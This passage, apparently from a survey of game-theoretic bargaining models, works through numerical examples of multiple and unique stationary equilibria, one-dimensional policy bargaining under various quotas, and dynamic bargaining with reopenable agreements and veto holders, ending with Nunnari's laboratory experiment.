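Parties 2 and 3 always propose to each other. The question is what party 1 does when it proposes. It can pass, or it can offer one of the others its threshold and keep what remains of the 0.4. Let μ be the probability that it makes a deal, with each of the others equally likely to be its partner, and let w be the threshold of parties 2 and 3. When party 1 proposes, party 2 gets w if party 1 passes, because the talks continue, and also if party 1 picks it. It gets nothing if party 1 picks party 3. Its threshold is therefore

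w = 0.9((1/3)(1 − w) + (1/3)w + (1/3)(1 − μ/2)w), which gives w = 6/(14 + 3μ).

If party 1 always passes, w is 0.429. To make a deal, it would have to give up more than the 0.4 that the deal creates, so passing is its best choice. If it always makes a deal, w is 0.353, so it keeps 0.047 and making a deal is its best choice. If it makes a deal with probability 1/3, w is exactly 0.4, and it is indifferent between passing and making a deal. These are the only three equilibria.

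| How often party 1 makes a deal when it proposes | Party 1's threshold | Thresholds of parties 2 and 3 | Total expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.429 each | 0.952 |
| One time in three | 0 | 0.400 each | 0.889 |
| Always | 0.014 | 0.353 each | 0.800 |

The equilibria arise because delay reinforces itself. When party 1 passes, parties 2 and 3 both keep their chance of a better deal, whereas a deal with party 1 would shut one of them out. The more often party 1 passes, the higher their thresholds become, and the less party 1 can gain by making them an offer. In the counting argument, the equilibria at the two ends each count as +1, and the middle one, where party 1 makes a deal one time in three, counts as −1. If the parties expected party 1 to make deals slightly more often than that, it would want to make one every time.

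Delay is good for the group as a whole here, because a round in which party 1 passes reduces the gain by 10%, while a deal with party 1 reduces it by 60%. Parties 2 and 3 prefer the equilibrium in which party 1 always passes, party 1 prefers the one in which it always makes a deal, and the model does not predict which will occur.

The same equations have three solutions only if a coalition with party 1 creates a gain between 0.353 and 0.429. Below 0.353, party 1 always passes, so the equilibrium payoffs are unique, though agreement may be delayed. Evdokimov shows that above 0.429 the parties agree immediately in every equilibrium, and the payoffs are again unique.

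### Conditions that restore uniqueness

Immediate agreement does not guarantee uniqueness in general. In Evdokimov's second example, a party can also act alone, ending the talks and leaving the others with nothing. Party 1 creates a value of 1 alone, parties 2 and 3 create 2 each alone, any pair creates 2.5, and all three together create 5. Party 1 is much less patient than the others and proposes in fifteen out of sixteen rounds, always offering a deal among all three.

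In one equilibrium, parties 2 and 3 always act alone, and the thresholds of parties 1, 2 and 3 are 2.217, 0.8 and 0.8. Party 2 would keep only 1.983 from a deal among all three, so it prefers the 2 it can create alone. In another equilibrium, parties 2 and 3 always propose the three-party deal, the thresholds are 1.5, 1.4 and 1.4, and party 2 keeps 2.1. If parties 2 and 3 include each other more often, their thresholds rise, so party 1 has to give them more and its own threshold falls. It falls by more than either of theirs rises, so parties 2 and 3 can each keep more from the larger deal and have a reason to propose it. A third equilibrium lies between these two, with thresholds of 2, 1 and 1. There are still multiple equilibria after small changes to the numbers.

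Evdokimov's theorem adds a second condition, M♮-concavity. It applies to any two coalitions that could reach an agreement and any party that belongs only to the first. It must be possible to move this party to the second coalition, or swap it for a party from the second, so that both coalitions can still reach an agreement and their combined gain is at least as large as before. If this condition holds and the parties agree immediately in every equilibrium, the stationary payoffs are unique.

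The second example fails the test. All three parties together create 5 and party 1 alone creates 1, for a total of 6. Moving party 2 from the full group to join party 1 leaves two pairs, which create only 5 in total. The third member adds so much to a coalition that splitting the group loses value. A common rule that becomes much more useful once everyone has joined can fail the test for the same reason. Payoffs can still be unique when the test fails. Evdokimov cites a 2009 result by Huibin Yan that payoffs are unique if the parties are interchangeable and equally patient, have equal chances of proposing, and never reduce the gain by joining, even if each additional member adds more than the last.

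With three parties and a quota of two, the condition always holds. For example, swapping parties 2 and 3 exchanges the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The same check shows that the condition holds when party 1 has a veto and needs one partner. Payoffs in the veto example therefore stay unique even if parties 2 and 3 contribute different amounts, as long as the parties always agree immediately. They do so if adding a party to a winning coalition never makes an agreement impossible or reduces the gain.

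Suppose a deal between parties 1 and 3 creates only 0.9, while parties 1 and 2, or all three together, still create 1. With δ = 0.9, party 1 now always picks party 2. Its veto is worth less because party 3 is a weaker substitute for party 2, so it expects 0.702 instead of 0.733. Party 2 expects 0.175 and party 3 expects 0.089.

Under Evdokimov's two conditions, if a party's contribution to every coalition it could join rises by some amount, its continuation value also rises, but by no more than that amount.

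### Dividing a burden

The parties may also have to divide a burden, such as cutting emissions or hosting an unpopular facility. *Multilateral Bargaining over the Division of Losses* (Kim and Lim, 2019) shows that stationary payoffs are then no longer unique, even though the total is fixed.

An example with three parties shows why. They must divide a burden of 1 that grows with each round of delay, and a proposal needs two votes to pass. The proposer can put the whole burden on one party and none on the other, which then votes yes. The proposer bears nothing either way, so it has no reason to prefer burdening one party over the other. When parties divide a gain, the proposer looks for the partner who will accept the least, which keeps the parties' thresholds close together, but nothing does that here. If party 1 burdens party 2, party 2 burdens party 3 and party 3 burdens party 1, each expects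 to bear one third. If parties 1 and 2 always burden party 3, and party 3 always burdens party 1, then party 3 expects to bear two thirds, party 1 one third and party 2 nothing.

A veto protects its holder but does not determine how the other parties share the burden. If party 1 must consent to every deal, and a round's delay raises the burden by less than half, party 1 bears none of it in any stationary equilibrium. When party 2 or 3 proposes, it puts the burden on the other. When party 1 proposes, it can put the burden on either of them, so each may expect to bear anywhere from one third to two thirds.

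## Bargaining over how strict a rule should be

When parties divide a gain or a burden, a proposer can win over a reluctant party by giving it a better share. This is harder when they are choosing a single rule for everyone. If several states are setting a common limit on a pollutant, tightening it to please one state also tightens it for the rest.

The usual model treats the possible rules as points on a line from 0, the laxest, to 1, the strictest. Each party has an ideal point, the rule it likes best. Its preferences are single-peaked if its payoff keeps falling as the rule moves away from that point in either direction. A party with single-peaked preferences and an ideal point of 0.5 prefers 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.1, but it could rank 0.3 and 0.6 either way.

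If the parties ignore history, each accepts any rule that is at least as good for it as waiting a round. With single-peaked preferences, these rules form an interval around the party's ideal point. Under unanimity, only rules in the overlap of all the parties' intervals, called the acceptance interval, can pass. Each proposer suggests the rule in the acceptance interval that is closest to its own ideal point.

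*Bargaining one-dimensional policies and the efficiency of super majority rules* (Cardona and Ponsatí, 2008) shows that the intervals of rules the parties would accept always overlap if payoffs are concave, meaning that each further step away from a party's ideal point lowers its payoff by at least as much as the step before. With concave payoffs, a party likes the average of the rules expected in the next round at least as much as the uncertain outcome of that round, and accepting the average now also avoids a round of delay. The average therefore lies in every party's interval.

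### Three vetoes and one threshold

Suppose three parties have ideal points 0, 0.5 and 1. Each party's payoff is 1 minus the distance between the rule and that party's ideal point, and each gets nothing until they agree. All three must consent, each is equally likely to propose, and the discount factor δ is 0.9.

If the proposals average 0.5, party 1, which wants the laxest rule, expects a payoff of 0.5. Waiting a round reduces this to 0.45, so party 1 accepts any rule up to 0.55. By the same calculation, party 3 accepts any rule from 0.45 upwards. The acceptance interval therefore runs from 0.45 to 0.55. Party 1 proposes 0.45, party 2 proposes 0.5 and party 3 proposes 0.55, which average 0.5 as assumed. Party 2 accepts any rule from 0.37 to 0.63, so its veto doesn't narrow the interval.

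There is no other stationary equilibrium. Cardona and Ponsatí prove that, under unanimity, only the parties with the laxest and strictest ideal points limit the interval. If the average proposal is m, the interval therefore runs from 0.9m to 0.1 + 0.9m. Suppose first that it contains party 2's ideal point. Then

m = (0.9m + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.9m)/3,

and the only solution is m = 0.5. If the whole interval lay below 0.5, parties 2 and 3 would both propose its upper end, and m would have to be 2/3, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out an interval above 0.5.

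For any δ, the interval runs from δ/2 to 1 − δ/2, so its width is 1 − δ. With δ = 0.99, it runs from 0.495 to 0.505, and as δ approaches 1 it shrinks to the single point 0.5.

Party 2's veto has no effect in this example, but its proposals do. If its ideal point is 0.2 instead of 0.5, it proposes the lower end of the interval, as party 1 does. With δ = 0.9 the interval then runs from 0.3 to 0.4, and in the limit the rule is 1/3. With these payoffs, the limiting rule equals the chance that the next proposer wants a stricter one. The exception is when that chance drops from above the rule to below it at some party's ideal point, in which case the parties settle there. The limit is therefore party 2's ideal point if that lies between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise whichever of these two numbers is nearer to it.

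Recognition probabilities matter for the same reason. If party 2's ideal point is 0.5 but party 1 makes 60% of the proposals and each of the others makes 20%, the limit is 0.4.

Herings and Predtetchinski (2010), in *One-dimensional bargaining with Markov recognition probabilities*, characterise the limit in a similar way when the chance of proposing next depends on who proposed last. They find no general link between this limit and either the median ideal point or the Nash solution, which was the limit when parties divided a unit. With equal chances of proposing and party 2's ideal point at 0.2, the limit is 1/3 but the Nash solution is about 0.36, because it gives weight to party 2's payoff even though party 2's veto never binds.

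### Majority and supermajority rules

When a proposal needs only q votes, the acceptance interval depends on two boundary parties. The lax boundary party and everyone with a stricter ideal point make up exactly q votes, as do the strict boundary party and everyone with a laxer ideal point. Cardona and Ponsatí prove that a rule can pass if and only if both boundary parties accept it.

Take five parties with ideal points 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 1, the same payoffs as before, and equal chances of proposing.

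| Votes needed | Ideal points of the boundary parties | Rules that no winning coalition wants to change | Acceptance interval, δ = 0.9 | Limit as δ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 (one party is both) | 0.2 | 0 to 0.441 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.204 to 0.344 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.36 to 0.46 | 0.4 |

The third column gives the core, the set of rules that no group with enough votes would all prefer to replace. With three votes, the core is just the median ideal point. A proposal on either side of the median needs the median party's vote, and that party rejects any rule worth less to it than δ times its average payoff from future proposals. As δ approaches 1, even the worst proposal it accepts must be almost as good for that party as the average, so all proposals must move towards its ideal point.

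With four votes, the proposals still converge as the parties become more patient, but patience does not determine which rule they converge on. If the parties are perfectly patient (δ = 1) and all expect a rule of 0.5, the party at 0.1 refuses anything stricter and the party at 0.7 refuses anything laxer, so no one gains by proposing anything else. The same reasoning works for 0.3 and every other rule in the core.

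A small loss from delay selects one of these rules. To avoid waiting a round, the lax boundary party accepts a rule slightly stricter than the average, and the strict boundary party accepts one slightly laxer. With these payoffs, each concession is about 1 − δ times the party's own payoff, because that is what it loses by waiting. The average stays in place only if the two concessions are equal when each is weighted by how often proposers use it. In the example with four votes, three of the five parties propose the lax end and two propose the strict end. At 0.26, the strict boundary party's payoff is 0.56 and the lax one's is 0.84, so the weighted concessions are equal: 0.6 × 0.56 = 0.4 × 0.84.

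The prediction under simple majority is therefore more robust. It requires knowing only the median ideal point, and Cardona and Ponsatí note that it holds however the parties share the right to propose. Under a higher quota, the limit also depends on each party's probability of being chosen to propose and on how quickly each boundary party's payoff falls with distance from its ideal point. Both are harder to observe.

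A higher quota can also make the outcome more certain. With ideal points 0, 0.5 and 1 and δ = 0.9, the interval is 0.45 to 0.55 under unanimity but 0.25 to 0.75 when two votes are enough. The average rule is 0.5 in both cases, so parties 1 and 3 expect the same payoff, but party 2's expected payoff falls from 0.967 under unanimity to 0.833 under majority rule. Cardona and Ponsatí find that when ideal points are spread symmetrically around the middle, unanimity is the only Pareto optimal quota, meaning the only one that cannot be changed to help some parties without hurting others. However, the parties in their model always agree at once, and Cardona and Ponsatí acknowledge that a higher quota seems to make failure more likely in real negotiations.

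### When the stationary equilibrium is unique

*Uniqueness of stationary equilibria in a one-dimensional model of bargaining* (Cho and Duggan, 2003) contains the earliest of these uniqueness results. The proposer is drawn at random, and each party's payoff falls with the square of the distance from its ideal point. The result requires a consent rule under which exactly one camp can win whenever the parties split into two. Among quota rules, only simple majority with an odd number of parties meets this condition.

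Cardona and Ponsatí (2006), in *Bargaining one-dimensional social choices*, let the parties propose in a fixed order instead. Their main condition is that a party concedes less to avoid a round's delay when the rule it expects is further from its ideal point. All concave single-peaked payoffs satisfy this condition. If each party's payoff is also symmetric around its ideal point, the stationary equilibrium is unique for every quota of two or more and every δ. Without symmetry, they prove uniqueness for quotas above half the parties if the parties are patient enough and a further regularity condition holds. Even without the regularity condition, all stationary equilibria converge to the same rule as δ approaches 1, whatever the order of proposers.

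Their two-party example shows what can happen when the main condition fails. Party 1's payoff is e^(1 − x), so it wants the laxest rule, and party 2's is eˣ, so it wants the strictest. To avoid a round's delay, either party will concede exactly −ln δ, which is 0.105 when δ = 0.9, whatever rule it expects in the next round. Party 1 can then always propose x and party 2 always propose x + 0.105, for any x from 0 to 0.895. The parties agree at once, but they could agree on almost any rule. Uniqueness fails for the same reason in Rubinstein's case with equal fixed costs of delay.

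These payoffs are convex, so each further step away from a party's ideal point lowers its payoff by less than the step before. A party might have such preferences if even a loose limit would force it to rebuild its operations, since a tighter one would then do it little further harm.

Cardona and Ponsatí (2008) prove uniqueness for every quota from simple majority to unanimity when proposers are chosen at random. They assume that the parties are equally patient, are equally likely to propose, and have concave payoffs that differ only in their ideal points. Cardona and Ponsatí (2011), in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibria in bargaining one-dimensional policies under (super) majority rules*, give sufficient conditions for uniqueness over the same range of quotas.

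Predtetchinski's *One-dimensional bargaining* (2011) allows concave payoffs of different shapes, unequal recognition probabilities and a general list of winning coalitions, but it establishes uniqueness only in the limit. There may be several stationary equilibria at a given δ, but they all converge to the same rule as δ approaches 1. If the parties share a discount factor, this rule is acceptable in every stationary equilibrium at every δ below 1. Likewise, each limit in the table above lies inside the interval for δ = 0.9. When discount factors differ, the limiting rule may lie outside the interval at given discount factors, but it is still unique if the discount factors approach 1 in a regular way.

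### When some parties like the status quo

All these results assume that every party prefers any rule to no agreement. That may be reasonable when the parties are choosing a site for a shared facility, but a party that wants few restrictions may be happy with no rule. Banks and Duggan (2003), in *A Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making*, let the status quo be any of the possible rules. The status quo stays in force until the parties adopt a new rule, which ends the talks.

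Under unanimity, if no alternative would make every party better off than the status quo, the status quo is the only stationary equilibrium outcome, however patient the parties are. If parties 1, 2 and 3 have ideal points 0, 0.5 and 1, this is true of every rule from 0 to 1, because any change is worse for party 1 or party 3. If the status quo is 0, party 1 vetoes every stricter rule and the rule stays at 0. If the parties instead get nothing until they agree, they settle on about 0.5. Both predictions are unique, so the predicted rule depends on which disagreement payoffs the modeller chooses.

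In an intermediate case, party 1 gets 0.6 per round while there is no rule and the others get nothing. Party 1 gains from an agreement only if the rule is laxer than 0.4. With δ = 0.9, the acceptance interval runs from 0.24 to 0.28, and parties 2 and 3 both propose its upper end. If party 1 gets 0.9 without a rule, the average proposal falls from 0.267 to 0.067. As party 1's payoff without a rule approaches 1, the agreed rule approaches 0, party 1's ideal point.

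Under other consent rules, whether the status quo survives depends on whether it is in the core. Banks and Duggan prove that, when the options lie on a line, a status quo in the core is the only stationary outcome, a situation political scientists call gridlock. In the same setting, they prove that a status quo outside the core is never proposed. In the five-party example, any status quo from 0.1 to 0.7 survives if a change needs four votes, but only 0.2 survives if it needs three.

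When the status quo is outside the core, proposals are closer to the core if the status quo is nearer to it or the parties are more patient. Banks and Duggan calculate this for majority rule with squared-distance payoffs. With three parties at 0, 0.5 and 1, a status quo of 0 and a discount factor δ of 0.9, the acceptance interval runs from 0.25 to 0.75. It narrows to 0.414 to 0.586 if δ rises to 0.99, and to 0.45 to 0.55 if δ stays at 0.9 but the status quo is 0.4. These figures assume that nobody can reopen the new rule, which would otherwise become the next status quo.

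### Rules with several parts

A rule may combine a limit with, for example, a reporting duty, so the parties bargain over two or more dimensions. Banks and Duggan show that a stationary equilibrium with immediate agreement still exists if payoffs are concave and continuous and meet a mild technical condition. They had proved existence in 2000 for the case in which any agreement is better than none. Proposers may have to randomise in these equilibria, and neither result guarantees uniqueness.

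One of Banks and Duggan's examples has two equilibria even though the core is a single point. Five parties choose a rule with two parts, and three votes are enough to pass it. One party's ideal point is the status quo, at the centre. The other four each want to raise or lower one part, so their ideal points are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A party's loss is the fourth power of the distance between its ideal point and the rule.

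In one equilibrium, everyone proposes the centre, and each outer party loses 1. In the other, which exists when δ is at least 0.75, every party proposes its own ideal point and the proposal passes. An outer party then expects to lose

(0 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 16)/5 = 5.

If the party at (1, 0) proposes its ideal point, its two neighbours each lose 4 by accepting. By refusing, they would lose 1 in the current round and then expect to lose 5, which amounts to 1 + 4δ, or 4.6 with δ = 0.9, so they accept. All five parties expect to do worse than in the first equilibrium, because the outer parties accept bad rules when they expect worse ones to follow. The second equilibrium persists when the parties are more patient, but it disappears if losses grow only with the square of the distance, because the neighbours then always refuse.

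The same fear strengthens a party that controls the agenda. When parties bargain over a single dimension, with squared-distance payoffs and majority rule, a party that makes every proposal can do no better than make the median party indifferent between the proposal and the status quo. If the median ideal point is 0.5, the status quo is 0.4 and the proposer wants 1, the result is 0.6 however patient the parties are. Duggan and Ma (2017), in *Extreme Agenda Setting Power in Dynamic Bargaining Games*, show that with several dimensions, the proposer can play different winning coalitions off against each other. Under majority rule with an odd number of parties and at least three dimensions, the outcome typically converges to the proposer's ideal point as the voters become patient. The same convergence occurs for any other quota below unanimity if there are enough dimensions.

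### When votes are public

Shaked's way of punishing a proposer is harder to use when the parties bargain over a position on a line, such as how strict a rule should be. They cannot give everything to whoever refuses a proposal, because a stricter rule that rewards one party also rewards everyone else who wants more strictness. Cho and Duggan (2009), in *Bargaining foundations of the median voter theorem*, find that in their majority-rule model, the proposals that can pass in any pure-strategy subgame perfect equilibrium all converge to the median ideal point as δ approaches 1. History-dependent strategies therefore make little difference in that model when the parties are patient.

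But Cho and Duggan (2015), in *A folk theorem for the one-dimensional spatial bargaining model*, show that this can fail if the parties vote simultaneously and everyone sees the votes. Patient parties can then sustain any rule on the line, provided that no party can impose a rule alone. If disagreement is worse for everyone than any rule, any positive δ is enough. This holds even though the parties never use weakly dominated votes.

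For example, suppose parties 1, 2 and 3 have ideal points 0, 0.5 and 1, a proposal needs two votes to pass, and everyone expects a rule of 0.9. Party 2 proposes 0.5 instead. Parties 1 and 2 both prefer 0.5, but each expects everyone else to vote no, so its own yes vote would not pass the proposal. If a party does vote yes alone, the next proposal moves slightly further from its ideal point, so each party does strictly better by voting no. The proposal fails, and the next proposer suggests 0.9 again. Party 2 would have done better to propose 0.9 at the start, because proposing 0.5 only delayed the same rule by a round.

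The strategies require very little patience from the parties, because the punishment for a lone yes vote can be tiny. They also work under unanimity when disagreement is worth nothing. But they depend on the voting procedure. With a secret ballot, nobody would know whom to punish. Having the parties reply in turn would prevent this kind of deadlock, as it does when they divide a unit.

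## When an agreed rule can be reopened

In the models so far, bargaining ends once the parties agree. In practice, legislatures amend their laws, and the parties to a standard can vote on a new version. The old rule usually stays in force until they do, so each agreement becomes the status quo for the next round of bargaining. A party then has to judge a proposal by both its terms and the later rules it is likely to lead to.

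Most models in which an agreed rule can be reopened follow a 1996 paper by David Baron. Each round starts with the rule from the previous round. A randomly chosen party proposes a replacement, and the parties vote on it. If it gets enough votes, it takes effect at once and becomes the new status quo. Otherwise the old rule applies for another round. In every round, the parties receive a payoff from the rule in force, so with a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a share of 0.4 that lasts forever is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4 in total.

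A stationary strategy in these models can depend on the past only through the current status quo. A rule is absorbing if the parties never replace it once they reach it.

### Unanimity protects whatever is in place

Suppose three equally patient parties divide one unit in every round, all three must consent to any change, and the current division is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Party 1 can refuse every proposal and keep 0.6 forever, so no equilibrium gives it less. Parties 2 and 3 can likewise secure 0.3 and 0.1. These amounts add up to the whole unit, so nobody can get more than its current share. The division is therefore absorbing. The same holds for every other division that leaves nothing unused, so the parties end up with whichever of these divisions they start from.

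Shaked's threats cannot change this, because a party that holds a share doesn't need anyone's cooperation to keep it. The parties can't agree on a temporary concession either. If party 1 wants the laxest rule and party 3 wants the strictest, party 3 will refuse to loosen a rule from 0.7 to 0.6 even temporarily, because party 1 would veto any return to 0.7.

Under unanimity, the parties have something to bargain over only if the status quo can be improved for everyone. Suppose the current division of a total of 1 is 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so that 0.4 goes unused. With δ = 0.9 and equal chances of proposing, each responder accepts its current share plus 0.12, and the proposer gets its current share plus 0.16. The parties would gain the same amounts if they divided the unused 0.4 once and for all. *Bargaining in standing committees with an endogenous default*, by Anesi and Seidmann (2015), shows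 that in general, under unanimity, the stationary payoffs are unique and equal those of the model in which the first agreement is final.

Under unanimity, the parties can still miss trades that would benefit them if they are not equally patient. Suppose the current shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the discount factors of parties 1 and 2 are 0.5 and 0.9. Party 1 could take 0.8 in this round and 0.3 in every later round, while party 2 takes 0 and then 0.5, and party 3 keeps 0.2. Party 1 would gain 0.4 now and lose 0.1 in present value from its later shares. Party 2 would lose 0.4 now and gain 0.9 in present value from its later shares. But once party 1 has 0.8, it will veto the drop to 0.3, so party 2 refuses the trade. Anesi and Seidmann find that every stationary equilibrium is inefficient when discount factors differ.

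### Without vetoes, patient parties can settle almost anywhere

Under majority rule, any two of the three parties can change the division, so a party can no longer protect its share alone. Stationary payoffs are still unique if the first agreement is final. Anesi and Duggan (2018), in *Existence and indeterminacy of Markovian equilibria in dynamic bargaining games*, show that they are no longer unique when the parties can reopen the agreement and are patient enough.

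Their construction uses a short list of divisions, such as these:

| Division | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Parties that protect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 2 and 3 |
| Y | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 and 3 |
| Z | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1 and 2 |

Each party gets its higher share in two of the divisions and its lower share in the third. If the status quo is on the list, every proposer keeps it, and the two parties getting their higher shares would reject any change. If the status quo is not on the list, party 1 proposes Y, party 2 proposes Z and party 3 proposes X, and the proposal passes.

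Suppose the status quo is Y, δ is 0.95, and party 2 tries to win party 3's vote by offering it the whole unit. Party 3 would gain 0.75 for one round. But the new status quo would not be on the list, so the next proposer would choose a division that is. With probability one third, that proposer would be party 2, which would propose Z and leave party 3 with 0.10 forever instead of 0.25. The expected loss is 0.05 in every later round, which is worth 0.95 today, more than the 0.75 gain, so party 3 refuses. The same reasoning works for every party and every listed division if δ is above 0.9375.

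Each of these three divisions starts from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, takes 0.1 from one party and gives 0.05 to each of the others. With δ = 0.95, giving each of the others any amount above 0.04 and up to 0.1 also works, if the one party loses twice that amount, so there is a continuum of stationary equilibria at the same discount factor. Taking 0.1 and giving 0.05 to each of the others also works from any other division of the whole unit that gives each party at least 0.1.

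The listed divisions can be wasteful. If the parties start from 0.2 each, the recipe's list includes 0, 0.3 and 0.3. With δ = 0.9, the parties can stay at that division forever and leave 0.4 unused. If party 1 proposes to take the unused 0.4 without changing the others' shares, parties 2 and 3 refuse because, although they would lose nothing in that round, they would no longer be at a protected division. Anesi and Seidmann also find that patient parties may waste a large share of the unit in every round when the rule is not unanimity. Parties that could talk to each other would have an obvious reason to abandon such an equilibrium. But Anesi and Duggan show in a companion paper that there can still be a continuum of equilibria when every absorbing rule is efficient.

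In the general theorem, a list of this kind is called a semi-simple solution. Each listed rule must have a winning coalition whose members all get their best payoff on the list from that rule, and each rule must be matched to a different member of such a coalition. No party may be indifferent among all the listed rules. If the parties are patient enough, then for any such list there is a stationary equilibrium in which the absorbing rules are exactly those on the list.

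The theorem covers consent rules under which any n − 1 parties can pass a proposal, any two winning coalitions share a member, and adding members to a winning coalition keeps it winning. A quota rule meets these conditions if its quota q is above n/2 and below n. The theorem also assumes that every party sometimes proposes. It doesn't cover unanimity or any other rule that gives someone a veto. A veto holder belongs to every winning coalition, so it would have to get its best payoff from every listed rule, and the others couldn't use any of those rules to punish it.

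For rules that are not simple divisions, the continuum result requires that small changes in the rule can move the parties' payoffs independently. Under a quota of q, this only needs to hold within every group of q + 1 parties. If the rule has at least q + 1 adjustable parts, the condition typically holds almost everywhere, so there are possible resting points near every rule. If the parties choose only how strict the rule should be, their preferences are single-peaked, and a majority decides, then no semi-simple solution exists, so this construction cannot produce multiple equilibria.

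### What a stationary strategy can still remember

Stationarity makes less difference here because the status quo is a record of what the parties did. In the example, a party that looks only at the current division can see whether it is on the list and respond accordingly, without remembering who proposed what.

A failed proposal, however, does not change the status quo, so stationary parties go on as if nobody had made it. Unlike Shaked's parties, they cannot reward a party for refusing, and they can punish a party only if a change has passed. This is why stationarity still gives a unique result under unanimity. When 0.4 of the unit is unused, history-dependent parties with a δ of at least one half could divide that 0.4 in any way, but stationary parties can divide it in only one way for each proposer.

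### Veto holders and stable sets

Vetoes also make the outcome more predictable when only some parties hold them. Anesi and Duggan (2016), in *Dynamic Bargaining and Stability with Veto Players*, consider a finite number of possible rules and patient parties who are never indifferent between two rules. If at least one veto holder sometimes proposes, then in any stationary equilibrium, each starting rule leads to exactly one absorbing rule. The parties cannot cycle among rules, because a veto holder never accepts a change that lowers its total expected payoff. If the talks could end at two different rules, the veto holder who proposes could wait for its turns and steer the talks to the rule it prefers.

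Anesi and Duggan identify the absorbing rules, which stay in place once adopted, using the stable set, a concept that von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced in 1944. One rule dominates another if all the members of some winning coalition prefer it. In a stable set, no rule dominates another, and every rule outside the set is dominated by at least one rule inside it. There may be several stable sets or none. Under an oligarchic consent rule, such as unanimity, the consent of all the veto holders is both necessary and sufficient, and there is exactly one stable set. It contains every rule to which no alternative is preferred by all the veto holders. Anesi and Duggan prove that in this case, if the parties are patient enough, the absorbing rules of every stationary equilibrium are exactly those in the stable set.

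The starting point may still not determine which of these rules the parties reach. Suppose three parties, each with a veto, get these payoffs per round:

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Rule B | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Rule C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B form the stable set, because everyone prefers A to C and any rule to none. If the parties start at C, they move to A, since party 1 would veto B. If they start with no rule and δ = 0.9, there are two equilibria. In one, everyone expects A. Party 1 then refuses B, because getting 3 from A a round later is worth 2.7 now, and the others accept A because refusing would only delay it. In the other, everyone expects B, and parties 2 and 3 refuse A because they would rather wait a round for B. So when the parties start with no rule, the result limits the outcome to A or B but doesn't determine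 which one they choose.

The link to stable sets can fail if the veto holders need extra votes. In one of Anesi and Duggan's examples, parties 1 and 2 have a veto but need the vote of party 3 or party 4. The stable set contains two rules, x and y. Parties 1 and 2 like x least and y most, while parties 3 and 4 like x most. Parties 3 and 4 could keep x forever by refusing every change. But when x is in place, each of them proposes a compromise that is the other's worst outcome, and the veto holders support both. Each therefore also votes for y to avoid the other's compromise, and only y is absorbing.

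### One veto holder takes almost everything

The same lack of trust does harm when one party has a veto and needs the agreement of one of two others. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, studies this case with three parties who divide one unit in every round and are equally likely to propose. For every discount factor and every starting division, he finds a stationary equilibrium in which the veto holder's share gets arbitrarily close to the whole unit.

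Suppose the veto holder has 0.4, party 2 has 0.6 and party 3 has nothing. If party 2 or 3 proposes, it takes the 0.6 and leaves the veto holder with 0.4. If the veto holder proposes, it gives party 3 part of party 2's share in exchange for its vote and keeps the rest.

Party 3 won't accept a tiny amount, because under the current division it may soon get to propose and take the whole 0.6. Let A be the total value today of each unit that a party without a veto holds when the other has nothing, including what it expects in later rounds. Let R be the value to party 3 of refusing. In the next round it proposes with probability one third and takes 0.6. Otherwise it either remains with nothing or receives an offer from the veto holder that is worth exactly as much to it as refusing. Therefore

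R = δ((1/3) × 0.6A + (2/3)R), which gives R = (δ/(3 − 2δ)) × 0.6A.

Party 3 thus accepts a fraction δ/(3 − 2δ) of the 0.6. With δ = 0.9 this fraction is 0.75, so party 3 accepts 0.45 and the veto holder's share rises to 0.55. The next time the veto holder proposes, it offers 75% of the 0.45 to party 2 in return for its vote. The veto holder's share never falls, because no proposal can pass without its consent.

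| δ | Fraction left to the others after each veto-holder proposal | Veto-holder proposals until the others hold under 0.05 | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 9 | 27 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 84 | 252 |

Patience strengthens the veto holder in one-off talks, but it slows the veto holder down when an agreed rule can be reopened, because patient parties demand more for a concession that weakens them in later rounds.

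The veto holder may even accept a smaller share at first. If the division is 0.4 for the veto holder, 0.5 for party 2 and 0.1 for party 3, and δ is 0.9, party 2 can propose 0.325 for the veto holder, 0.675 for itself and nothing for party 3. The veto holder agrees because it can then win party 3's vote with a smaller share.

The right to propose affects how quickly the veto holder gains and how much it ends up with. If it makes every proposal, it needs at most two to get the whole unit, but if it never proposes, it keeps exactly its initial share in the equilibrium Nunnari constructs.

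When δ is below 0.6, the only absorbing division in any subgame perfect equilibrium, including history-dependent ones, is the one in which the veto holder owns everything. When δ is above 0.68, there are also stationary equilibria in which all three parties keep positive shares forever. Nunnari excludes these with two conditions, continuity and consistency. Under continuity, a small change in the status quo changes expected payoffs only slightly. Under consistency, a party without a veto that proposes one division when another could also pass never reverses that choice under a different status quo. In stationary equilibria that meet both conditions, the veto holder owning everything is the only absorbing division, provided the veto holder ever proposes.

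### Nunnari's experiment

Nunnari tested the model with 96 students at the University of California San Diego in 2012 and 2013. They played in groups of three that changed after each game, and one member of each group had a veto. In every round the group divided 60 tokens, worth $2 in total, starting from a random division. Each member entered a proposal, the computer picked one, and it replaced the status quo if the veto holder and at least one other member voted for it. After each round, a die roll determined whether the game continued. The chance of continuing, which corresponds to δ, was 0.5 in four sessions and 0.75 in the other four. The sessions produced 320 games with δ = 0.5 and 160 with δ = 0.75.

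The veto holder's average share grew over time, and it was larger when δ was 0.5, as the theory predicts. Once the veto holder had at least 40 tokens, the group moved back in only 2% of rounds with δ = 0.75 and 3% with δ = 0.5. Veto holders also gave more for support in the more patient groups. Their partner gained an average of 9.0 tokens in proposals that passed with δ = 0.75, compared with 5.8 with δ = 0.5.

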